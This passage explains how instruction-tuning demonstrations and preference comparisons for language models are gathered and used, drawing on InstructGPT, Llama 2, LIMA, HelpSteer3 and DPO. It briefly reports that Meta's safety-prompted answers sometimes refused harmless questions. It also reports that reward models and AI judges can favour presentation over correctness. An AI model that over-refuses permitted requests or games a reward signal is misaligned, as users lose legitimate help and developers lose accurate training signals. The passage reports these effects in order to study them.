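The mix of tasks can matter more than the number of examples. Ouyang and colleagues also trained two GPT-3 models on conventional language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from the FLAN collection for one and about a million from T0 for the other. Annotators preferred the model trained on about 13,000 demonstrations to either of these in at least 70% of comparisons. The researchers attribute this to conventional datasets favouring tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering,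 which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

Prompts can come from annotators, users or models. OpenAI began with annotators, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Annotators made up some tasks freely and based others on uses that customers had described when applying for access. They also wrote instructions that each came with several questions and answers. Software turned each question into a separate training example, with the other pairs as context. Annotators supplied the prompts for 11,295 of the 12,725 training demonstrations, but this total counts each of those examples separately, so they wrote fewer than 11,295 separate instructions.

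Customers' prompts became useful once an early model could follow instructions. The team took them only from a test interface that warned users their prompts could be used. It removed prompts that shared a long opening with another and filtered out personal information. It also kept at most about 200 prompts per customer, so that one company's thousands of nearly identical requests could not dominate the data.

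For Llama 2, annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. This avoids using customers' data, but the prompts annotators invent may differ from those users write.

### Writing, reviewing and formatting

Guidelines matter most when two aims conflict. *Llama 2* told writers to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness first, even above truthfulness. Writers who correctly followed their own project's guidelines would therefore have answered the same risky request differently.

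Projects also differ in how writers may check facts. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that volunteers for OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, often looked things up before answering. The software company Databricks asked its employees to write the Dolly dataset using no website except Wikipedia, according to the dataset's description on DagsHub.

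At Meta, a team of content managers then read the answers and approved those that fitted the earlier conversation, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no writing errors and broke no safety rule. They could fix small faults, but had to reject an answer that needed major changes and explain what was wrong. Factual accuracy was not one of the criteria, so an answer with a false claim could meet all four. However, the writers had instructions to be truthful, and reviewers may have checked facts anyway.

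Conversations with several turns take more organising. Kilcher and colleagues had volunteers build them one message at a time, as trees. An opening prompt receives several answers, each answer can receive several follow-up questions, and every path from the opening prompt is a valid conversation. With two answers, two follow-ups to each and one reply to each follow-up, 11 messages make four conversations of four messages each, which would take 16 messages if written separately. If a volunteer leaves halfway through a conversation, somebody else can write the next message.

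Before training, software converts each conversation into one sequence of text, with markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. If the markers are missing or inconsistent, the model may not learn when to stop, or may write the user's next message itself.

### From a weak answer to a finished record

Suppose a prompt reads: "Explain to my six-year-old why the Moon changes shape. Three sentences at most." An annotator submits this:

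> I always tell my kids that the Moon is playing hide and seek. It changes shape because the Earth's shadow covers part of it. The Moon is waxing when the shadow moves away and we see more of its surface, and waning when the opposite happens. When more than half is lit, we call it a gibbous moon.

After review, the answer becomes:

> The Moon is always a round ball, and the Sun lights up one side of it. As the Moon travels around the Earth, we sometimes see a lot of the bright side and sometimes only a little. That's why it can look like a big circle one night and a thin banana a couple of weeks later.

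The example is invented, but the guidelines come from real projects:

| Fault | Change | Guideline behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| "My own kids" | Deleted | Write as an AI assistant (LIMA) |
| The Earth's shadow, which causes eclipses and not phases | Replaced with the sunlit side | Be truthful (Llama 2) |
| Five sentences | Cut to three | Follow the prompt's instructions (Llama 2) |
| "It's surface" | Deleted with its sentence | No spelling or grammar errors (Llama 2) |
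| "Waxing", "waning", "gibbous" | Deleted | Be clear (Llama 2) |

Meta's rules would require the reviewer to send this answer back, because little of it survives. The phrase about the annotator's children is harmless in a forum post, but a model trained on many such answers might tell users that it has children. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues automatically discarded answers containing "I" or "my" when they collected examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

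The finished record contains the prompt and the approved answer, usually with details such as the task category and the writer's ID. Most platforms can also keep the rejected draft and the reviewer's comments, but instruction tuning uses only the prompt and the approved answer.

### How OpenAI chose its writers

OpenAI hired its contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the pass mark was about 75% agreement with the choices Ouyang and colleagues had made. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a pass mark of about 6.

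The researchers also asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate could judge for offensive content. They wanted a team that could recognise it across many groups, but they could not legally hire people by demographic group.

The people chosen went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers revised the instructions throughout the project, partly because some proved confusing or inconsistent. Later answers may therefore follow slightly different rules from earlier ones. ImageNet had a similar problem, and its annotators had to revisit images after a rule changed.

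Meta's selection process for Llama 2 was longer, with four tests. One took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading and writing style. In another, candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26. In the last, they wrote answers to at least six prompts. Both companies measured candidates' agreement with their staff, which makes the answers more consistent but also means that the models imitate people selected partly for sharing the developers' judgement.

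### How many demonstrations are enough?

In 2023, several teams published instruction datasets of very different sizes, and a debate followed about whether quantity or quality mattered more.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725 training demonstrations | About 40 contractors |
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 demonstrations | A language model |
| Dolly (2023) | 15,014 demonstrations | Databricks employees |
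| OpenAssistant (2023) | 69,614 answers within conversations | Mostly volunteers |
| LIMA (2023) | 1,000 demonstrations | Mostly forum users and the researchers |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 demonstrations | Annotators hired through vendors |

Stanford's Alpaca supported the case for generating examples cheaply and in quantity. Databricks' *Hello Dolly* (2023) describes the surprise that tuning on a generated dataset as small as Alpaca's made a model behave like ChatGPT. Kilcher and colleagues objected that generated datasets lacked complexity and creativity. Their alternative drew on more than 13,500 volunteers writing in 35 languages, though a small number of very active people supplied a large share of the messages. Its total of 161,443 messages includes 8,576 that models wrote and more than 52,000 opening prompts that nobody had answered.

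Databricks wanted data written by people without ChatGPT, and turned the writing into a game for its staff. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, acknowledged in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) that close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries were still a biased sample. Even with human-written data, the resulting model had difficulty with mathematics, programming, dates and factual accuracy, among other things, according to the model card on Microsoft Azure's *databricks-dolly-v2-12b* page.

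LIMA made the strongest case for quality. Zhou and colleagues selected 750 questions and answers from online communities, wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection. They kept the prompts varied and the style of the answers uniform. In 300 comparisons, people judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a model the team had trained from the same pretrained model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

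The researchers argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. In smaller experiments, filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the model's average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold made no clear difference. However, ChatGPT did the grading, and the examples all came from Stack Exchange, so the result is stronger evidence against adding similar examples than against using large datasets in general.

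LIMA has fewer than a tenth as many answers as InstructGPT, but they contain roughly as much text. LIMA's answers average nearly 700 tokens, while InstructGPT's average about 43. By my calculation from the published averages, LIMA's 1,000 answers contain roughly 685,000 tokens, and InstructGPT's 14,378, including those for validation, contain about 620,000. The two models split text into tokens differently, so these totals are only roughly comparable.

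A few examples can still have a large effect when they show the model something new. LIMA's original dataset contained no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in a test. After the team added 30 such conversations and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46.

When tuning Llama 2, Meta set aside millions of examples from other sources and got better results from fewer, carefully made ones. It stopped collecting them at 27,540. Meta also found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models. When it compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the tuned model, the model's were often just as good. The *Llama 2* paper gives this as a reason to move annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

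*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) later showed what LIMA's favourable comparisons may have missed. It compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model gave many wrong answers to new problems, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its answers more often. A thousand good examples can teach a model to sound like a capable assistant, and a judge that rewards presentation may miss mathematical errors.

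### Repairing weak demonstrations

If people struggle to write good answers, a developer could leave the demonstrations as they are and correct the model afterwards with preference comparisons. In January 2025, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested an alternative that uses the comparisons to correct the demonstrations:

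1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the other half, so that it cannot simply repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask an annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace an existing answer if the annotator prefers the new one, up to a fixed share of the dataset per round.
5. Train a fresh model on the revised dataset, then repeat.

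The annotator doesn't have to be very accurate to improve the data. Suppose each of 300 pairs has exactly one correct answer, and the new answer is correct in half of them. An annotator who picks correctly 60% of the time will fix 90 demonstrations and spoil 60, a net gain of 30.

Most of the experiments used small models in place of unreliable people. The small models wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons used to train larger models on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. The larger models did better than the small ones, but worse than models trained on correct answers. Using direct preference optimization (DPO) to train them further on the comparisons added little or nothing. Iterative label refinement did better than DPO in all four settings.

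The researchers think DPO failed to improve the model because of the penalty it uses to keep a model close to its starting point. When comparisons are unreliable, a weak penalty lets the model learn the annotator's mistakes. A strong penalty prevents this but also keeps the model close to what it learned from faulty demonstrations. DPO did improve the model when the researchers supplied perfect comparisons for the mathematics task.

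They also tested the method with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions, and up to a minute for each comparison, without looking anything up. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", described an unmapped woodland. Another then chose the model's answer, which correctly described a machine-learning method. In each of the two rounds, for over 20% of the instructions, participants were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better. Although the team replaced at most 100 answers a round, the model improved more than it did with DPO.

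This is good evidence that comparisons can make up for hurried writing, but weaker evidence about questions people can't judge at all. The workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable, since the results resembled those of the simulations with reliable comparisons. Ye and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, the method used for InstructGPT. Participants chose fewer of the model's answers in the later round, so the gains may shrink with repetition.

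### Answers that models write

Label refinement replaces some human answers with a model's. Many developers now use models to generate most or all of a dataset. They typically start with a small set of human-written tasks, show a few to a model and ask for more like them. The model then answers the new prompts, and software removes near-duplicates and poor answers. For Alibaba's Qwen models, developers tagged instructions by topic and complexity, selected a varied set and had a model rewrite them to be harder, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025).

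Model-written answers must be filtered before they are used for training. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with model answers without having anyone compare the answers, the trained models got worse. Meta had the Llama 2 model write several answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained on the best. People still contributed their judgement, but by comparing answers instead of writing them.

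Training on selected answers can still narrow what a model does well. One version of Llama 2, trained only on answers from the previous version, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then began including the best answers from all earlier versions, and reports that this largely solved such problems. Meta also generated cautious answers by adding an instruction to be safe and responsible, then removed the instruction before training. Some of these answers were vague or refused harmless questions, and training on them would have taught the model to do the same.

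Chalkidis read the public documentation for six families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and concluded that models now generate most of the data used to shape their behaviour. The evidence for "most" comes from Meta's report on Llama 3 and Alibaba's on Qwen 2.5. In the 2025 documentation for GPT-5 and Claude 4, the developers do not explain whether or how they used human-made data.

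OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's training data combines generated data with professionals' work, but does not say how many demonstrations people still write. Its account suggests that some of the remaining human work has moved from everyday questions, which models can answer themselves, to tasks that require professional experience.

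## How are preference comparisons collected, and what does the model learn from them?

People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so comparisons can still improve a model that writes about as well as its annotators, as Llama 2 often did. But a single comparison contains much less information than a demonstration, so developers need many comparisons and a formula that turns choices into scores.

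### One comparison from start to finish

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for a large set of comparisons that the chip maker NVIDIA commissioned. In one example, the question is who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. Response 2 gives the right date and city but names England, which lost the final.

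Prompts like this often come from real users. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT's reward model, although annotators wrote most of the prompts for the demonstrations. Teams usually filter user prompts before annotators see them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered out personal information and near-duplicates, limited each character to 3% of the conversations, and made sure at least 10% of the samples were opening turns.

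Next, software generates the answers. Two answers from one model at the same settings may be too similar to compare, so Meta drew Llama 2's pairs from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is. Answers can also differ in ways that have little to do with quality. Nie and colleagues therefore filtered pairs by their differences in length and emoji count, to stop the reward model from learning to score those features.

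The platform should then shuffle the two answers, in case annotators favour whichever they read first. NVIDIA's scores run from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). They averaged −0.003, so annotators as a group favoured neither position.

The annotator reads the conversation and both answers, and checks the facts. NVIDIA's annotators could use a search engine but not a language model. A search shows that Spain beat England in Berlin on 14 July 2024, so Response 1 contains two mistakes and Response 2 contains one. Under the guidelines, annotators weigh the effect of mistakes instead of counting them. The annotator therefore prefers Response 1, because it correctly names the winner, which is what the user wanted to know.

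The annotator also says how much better the answer is. NVIDIA's guidelines reserve "much better" for clear-cut cases, such as a fully correct answer against one with a major mistake, so "better" fits here. A sentence or two of explanation follows, which helps a reviewer tell a considered choice from a guess. Several annotators judge the same pair, and software combines their scores and removes doubtful items. The exported record might look like this (the individual scores are invented):

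| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Who won the Euro 2024? |
| Response 1 | Spain, on 13 July in Munich |
| Response 2 | England, on 14 July in Berlin |
| Annotators' scores | −2, −2, −3 |
| Overall score | −2 |
| Reason | Response 1 names the right winner |

Before training, software usually reduces each comparison to a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one, sometimes with the overall score. Training rarely uses the annotator's reason for the choice.

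### Five ways to record a preference

| Format | What the annotator does | What one prompt yields | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Picks the better of two answers | One pair | No record of how close the choice was |
| Graded choice | Also states how much better it is | One pair with a strength | People use the scale differently |
| Ranking | Orders K answers from best to worst | Up to K(K − 1)/2 pairs | A lot of reading, and pairs that overlap |
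| Attribute scores | Scores each answer for accuracy, clarity and so on | Several numbers per answer | More decisions per answer |
| Edit | Improves an answer | A new answer, and a pair with the old one | Takes the longest |

For Llama 2, Meta had annotators compare two responses at a time instead of ranking longer lists, so that the comparisons would cover more varied prompts. It collected over 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators also rated how much better their chosen response was on a four-level scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure".

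A choice between two answers cannot show that both are bad. In 35% of Llama 2's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, but the annotator still had to pick one. Meta therefore collected a separate safety label. It left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that safer answers are better.

InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking shows which answer is preferred in every possible pair, so 4 answers give 6 pairs and 9 answers give 36. The 33,207 training prompts would have produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, not counting ties, which the team dropped. Before ranking, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts.

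Thirty-six pairs from one ranking of nine answers provide less information than 36 separate judgements. If the annotator misreads the best answer and puts it last, eight pairs come out wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over to new answers. Each answer could appear in up to eight pairs, so the model was trained on it repeatedly. Processing all of a prompt's pairs together solved the problem and saved computation, because the model then processed each answer only once.

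Attribute scores help explain why an answer won. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts give both detailed scores and overall rankings to calibrate the AI judges behind a search tool on RedNote, a Chinese social platform. One group of experts saw the automatic grader's reasoning and another did not, because people may trust such reasoning too readily. Annotators of photographs similarly tend to confirm a suggested class. Senior experts settled cases where the groups disagreed.

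Rewriting or editing answers is useful when neither answer is good enough. Meta's annotators tested whether chatbot characters kept to their descriptions, and wrote a new answer if both of the model's answers failed. The new answer can serve as a demonstration. If an annotator instead edits the better of two answers, the edited version, the original and the rejected answer rank in that order, which gives three preference pairs.

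### How choices become scores

A reward model is usually a language model in which developers have replaced the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts these numbers to fit the annotators' choices. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

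Say the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

| | Annotator chose A | Annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of that choice | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
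| Strength of the correction | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The last row is the slope of the loss, which equals 1 minus the probability in the first row. If the annotator chose A, training moves the scores slightly further apart, and if the annotator chose B, it pushes them towards each other 2.7 times as hard. As with unlikely tokens in a demonstration, a surprising label changes the model more than an expected one, whether the annotator noticed something subtle or clicked the wrong button.

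Across many pairs, binary choices can still show how strong a preference is. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1 point more than B. If 95 prefer it, the loss is lowest when the difference is about 3 points.

Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero. For the same reason, a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first answer is better. Nie and colleagues tried to find difficult prompts by looking for low average scores, but this was unreliable because the scores often reflected style and the length of the conversation.

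When annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, the developer can include that strength in the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. A margin of 1 raises the loss in the example from 0.31 to 0.69, the same as for two equal scores without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. NVIDIA instead multiplies the loss by the strength, so a "better" (2) counts twice as much as a "slightly better" (1).

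*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA project, compared these approaches on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Multiplying by strength gave 92.7%, against 91.5% for the plain formula. A model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, and combining scores with comparisons raised this to 93.7%. These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues later stopped using RewardBench because top models scored close to the maximum and some answer pairs contained clues to which answer was better. Still, the gain from combining scores with comparisons suggests that the two formats record partly different information.

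### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs and the same Bradley-Terry formula, but applies them directly to the language model. It builds on a mathematical result about reinforcement learning with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal model for a given reward r is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

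Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) scales the results so that they add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the next step, which is to solve this for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other. The remaining terms involve only the language model being trained, π, and its starting version. An answer's "score" is now β times the change in its log-probability since training began.

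Before the first update, the model's log-probabilities haven't changed, so every pair has a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 6 and lowers that of the rejected one by 4, with β set to 0.1, the difference in scores is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, which again gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls further.

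*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reports that the method performs similarly to or better than reinforcement learning, with almost no tuning. Later experience with DPO has been less favourable. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning because it had substantially outperformed DPO with similar data in NVIDIA's earlier experiments. Nie and colleagues kept DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style. For the main training, they first used an online version of DPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers, and then switched to another reinforcement learning method, which increased user engagement by a further 1.5%.

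One likely reason is that a reward model can score any number of answers that no annotator has seen. Ordinary DPO learns only from the answer pairs in its dataset, so it depends more on which models wrote those answers.

### HelpSteer3-Preference in full

Few companies publish their comparisons together with the guidelines, the filtering rules and the results of training on them. NVIDIA did all of this for HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains 40,476 samples in four parts:

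| Part | Samples | Source of prompts | Vendor | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | Scale AI | None |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | WildChat | Scale AI | A degree in a relevant subject |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated | Fluency in the language |

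WildChat and ShareGPT are public collections of people's conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, the team generated answers with two of 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and whose terms allowed commercial use. In longer conversations, it also replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns with text from these models. The replacements could make a conversation unnatural, but a check of about 100 conversations suggested that they rarely did.

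More than 6,400 annotators worked on the dataset, with three to five independently annotating each sample. They skipped prompts that contained personal data, asked for unsafe content, or requested medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset leaves out some subjects where a bad answer can do the most harm.

Annotators first scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or "neither response is valid". The scale had no midpoint, so if two answers seemed equally good, annotators had to mark the shorter one as slightly better. The guidelines also tied the strength of the preference to the helpfulness scores, so "much better" required a gap of at least two points.

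The ban on language models helps ensure that the preferences NVIDIA paid for are human. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which had labelled some earlier datasets, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. An annotator who secretly asked a chatbot which answer was better would add the same bias to the data. Both vendors took measures to prevent this.

The team then filtered the scores in four steps:

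1. Remove the sample if any annotator chose "neither response is valid".
2. Keep the three scores that are closest to each other.
3. Remove the sample if those three still differ by more than 2 points.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

Five annotators might give −3, −2, −2, 1 and 2. The rule keeps the three closest scores, here the first three, and records a −2, so the overall score does not reflect the two people who preferred the other answer. This makes the labels cleaner and also raises the dataset's published agreement figure. If the three closest scores are −1, 1 and 1, the result rounds to 0. NVIDIA published such ties but did not train reward models on them.

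To see what the data could teach, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of it, each time starting from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used two tests in which one answer is correct and the other contains an error:

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| The three English parts | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four parts | 78.5% | 68.9% |
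| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Best reward model in the test's original paper | 70.1% | 64.3% |

The two best results come from different models, and a model trained on all the data did worse than either. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models learning different style preferences, especially about length, from different parts of the data. The model trained only on code comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would get about half right. Its annotators had looked for helpful comments and good coding style as well as correct code, whereas the test considers only correctness. The reward model may have learned the criteria in the annotators' guidelines, which differed from the test's.

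The team also used the reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B itself with reinforcement learning. The English reward model raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. The multilingual one raised it only to 69.8, despite having the best result on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. An older NVIDIA reward model that scored 70.7% on RM-Bench raised it to 80.7. Language models graded the answers, so their biases may explain part of the gap, but a reward model that scores high on a test does not necessarily train a better model.

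Annotators from the two vendors also used the scale differently. Scale AI's annotators most often gave scores near −2 or 2, while scores from Translated's annotators clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. The code prompts came from the same ShareGPT collection as the multilingual ones, yet their scores are as strong as those in Scale AI's other work, which somewhat supports the first explanation. Giving both vendors the same items would show which explanation is right.

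NVIDIA's loss function weights each pair by the strength of preference the annotator recorded. If one vendor's annotators habitually choose "better" where another's choose "slightly better", the first vendor's pairs count twice as much in training.

### Why comparisons age

Unlike a box around a cyclist in an image, a comparison between two answers becomes less useful as language models improve, even though it still correctly records which answer the annotator preferred. Answers from a weak model often differ in obvious ways, such as whether they follow the instruction at all. A stronger model's answers may all follow the instruction, so the reward model has to recognise subtler differences between them, which the older comparisons rarely contain.

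Slight preferences are harder for a model to learn than strong ones. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice in 80.7% of pairs where they rated one answer "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of pairs they rated "negligibly better/unsure".

Nie and colleagues measured the ageing directly. They trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to a certain date in 2024, and tested them on four batches of comparisons:

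| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

In less than a month, the September model lost most of its advantage over guessing, which would score about 50%. On conversations between annotators and the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%. Changes in the chatbot are probably not the only reason, because pairs within a batch may also share topics and annotators. Retraining with the new batches restored the accuracy, and the December model did about as well as the earlier models on the old batches, or slightly better. Old comparisons can therefore stay in the training data, as long as the team keeps adding new ones.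 Nie and colleagues credit this partly to keeping their guidelines nearly the same between batches.

The usual remedy is to repeat the whole cycle. For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, trained new reward models on them and used these to improve the chat model. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers. Meta's social chatbots went through 15 versions in a similar way. Version 12 shows the risk of relying too much on one reward model between rounds. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in a live test. The team then set a ceiling of 65% for this win rate.

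With DPO, the source of the answers has a more direct effect, because the model trains on the pairs themselves. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, found that EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own answers. When it trained on pairs from another model, aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and its scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. Poor answers from aya-3B probably do not explain the difference, because aya-3B itself improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on them.

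However, models sometimes learn more from answers written elsewhere than from their own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) compared the two sources over two rounds of training. Llama 3 consistently gained more from its own answers, but the results varied between models, and answers from elsewhere could be more effective early on, perhaps because the model could not yet write good answers itself.

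HelpSteer3-Preference also shows that old comparisons of other models' answers can still be valuable. Its answers came from 17 models, none of them in the Llama family, yet reward models trained on those answers greatly improved Llama 3.3, which came out later. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes how developers can get fresh pairs without keeping annotators on call throughout training. They generate a batch of answers with the current model, have people or a reward model judge them, and mix them with older data.

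### Comparisons and reactions from users

Chatbot users provide a steady supply of new data, because products such as ChatGPT sometimes show them two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted from their question, whereas annotators have to infer it from the prompt, a weakness that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in their own data. But users haven't read any guidelines, seldom check facts and may click on either answer just to carry on. The developer usually cannot ask them to explain their choice.

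Published accounts give more detail about reactions to single answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which answers from its Meta AI chatbot would receive a "love" reaction. Users gave this reaction to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers raised the share of loved answers to 10% in their million training examples, because a model trained on the original mix could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no reaction.

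A reaction is harder to interpret than a comparison because the user saw only one answer. Someone may love an answer because it brings good news, and most people who don't react are not expressing dislike. The researchers therefore combined the reward model based on reactions with two others, a safety model and a helpfulness model trained on expert annotators' comparisons.

For the social chatbots, Nie and colleagues tried five signals, including thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and used only thumbs up and continued conversation to help select answers for further training. Real users' conversations also supplied many of the pairs for the main reward model, but trained annotators decided which answer was better.

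## When annotators disagree about the better answer, is one of them wrong?

Sometimes one of them is wrong. An annotator who preferred an answer naming England as the winner of Euro 2024 would have missed an error that a quick search could reveal. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a disagreement that cannot be resolved by looking up a fact. A user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split over whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word answer was better.

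In most published projects, two people who compare the same answers make the same choice about three-quarters of the time. That rate alone does not show how many of the disagreements are mistakes. Whether an annotator who disagrees is wrong also depends on what the developer wanted the annotators to do.

### How often annotators agree

The best-documented figures come from early projects at OpenAI. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the best of four texts and agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The annotators they hired through Scale AI matched the researchers' choices only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

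In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked much more closely with their annotators. The researchers explained their own choices during training, answered questions in a chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), annotators compared answers that cited web pages. Each pair took about ten minutes because the annotators checked whether the sources supported the claims.

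Two later projects show how much the task matters. In *RMB* (2024), a test for reward models, students judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas and could call a tie.

| Project | Who judged | Agreement | Treatment of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators, training data | 72% | Left out |
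| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotator and researcher, by difficulty and skill | About 65% to 85% | Left out |
| WebGPT | Two annotators | 73% | Half an agreement if only one chose a tie |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators who produced training data | 72.6% | Not given |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators who produced none | 77.3% | Not given |
| RMB, helpfulness | Students | 70% | Not given |
| RMB, harmlessness | Students | 86% | Not given |
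| Distill, Debate, Discover | Two people | 44% | A third possible answer |

The agreement rate depends on how ties are counted, which the last column shows. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. They choose the same answer for 60 and opposite answers for 20, and for the other 20 only one of them calls a tie. Leaving out the ties gives an agreement rate of 60/80, or 75%. Counting each tie as half an agreement gives 70%, and requiring an exact match gives 60%. The 44% for research ideas is therefore less alarming than it looks. It also comes from a small sample, with a confidence interval of 30% to 58%.

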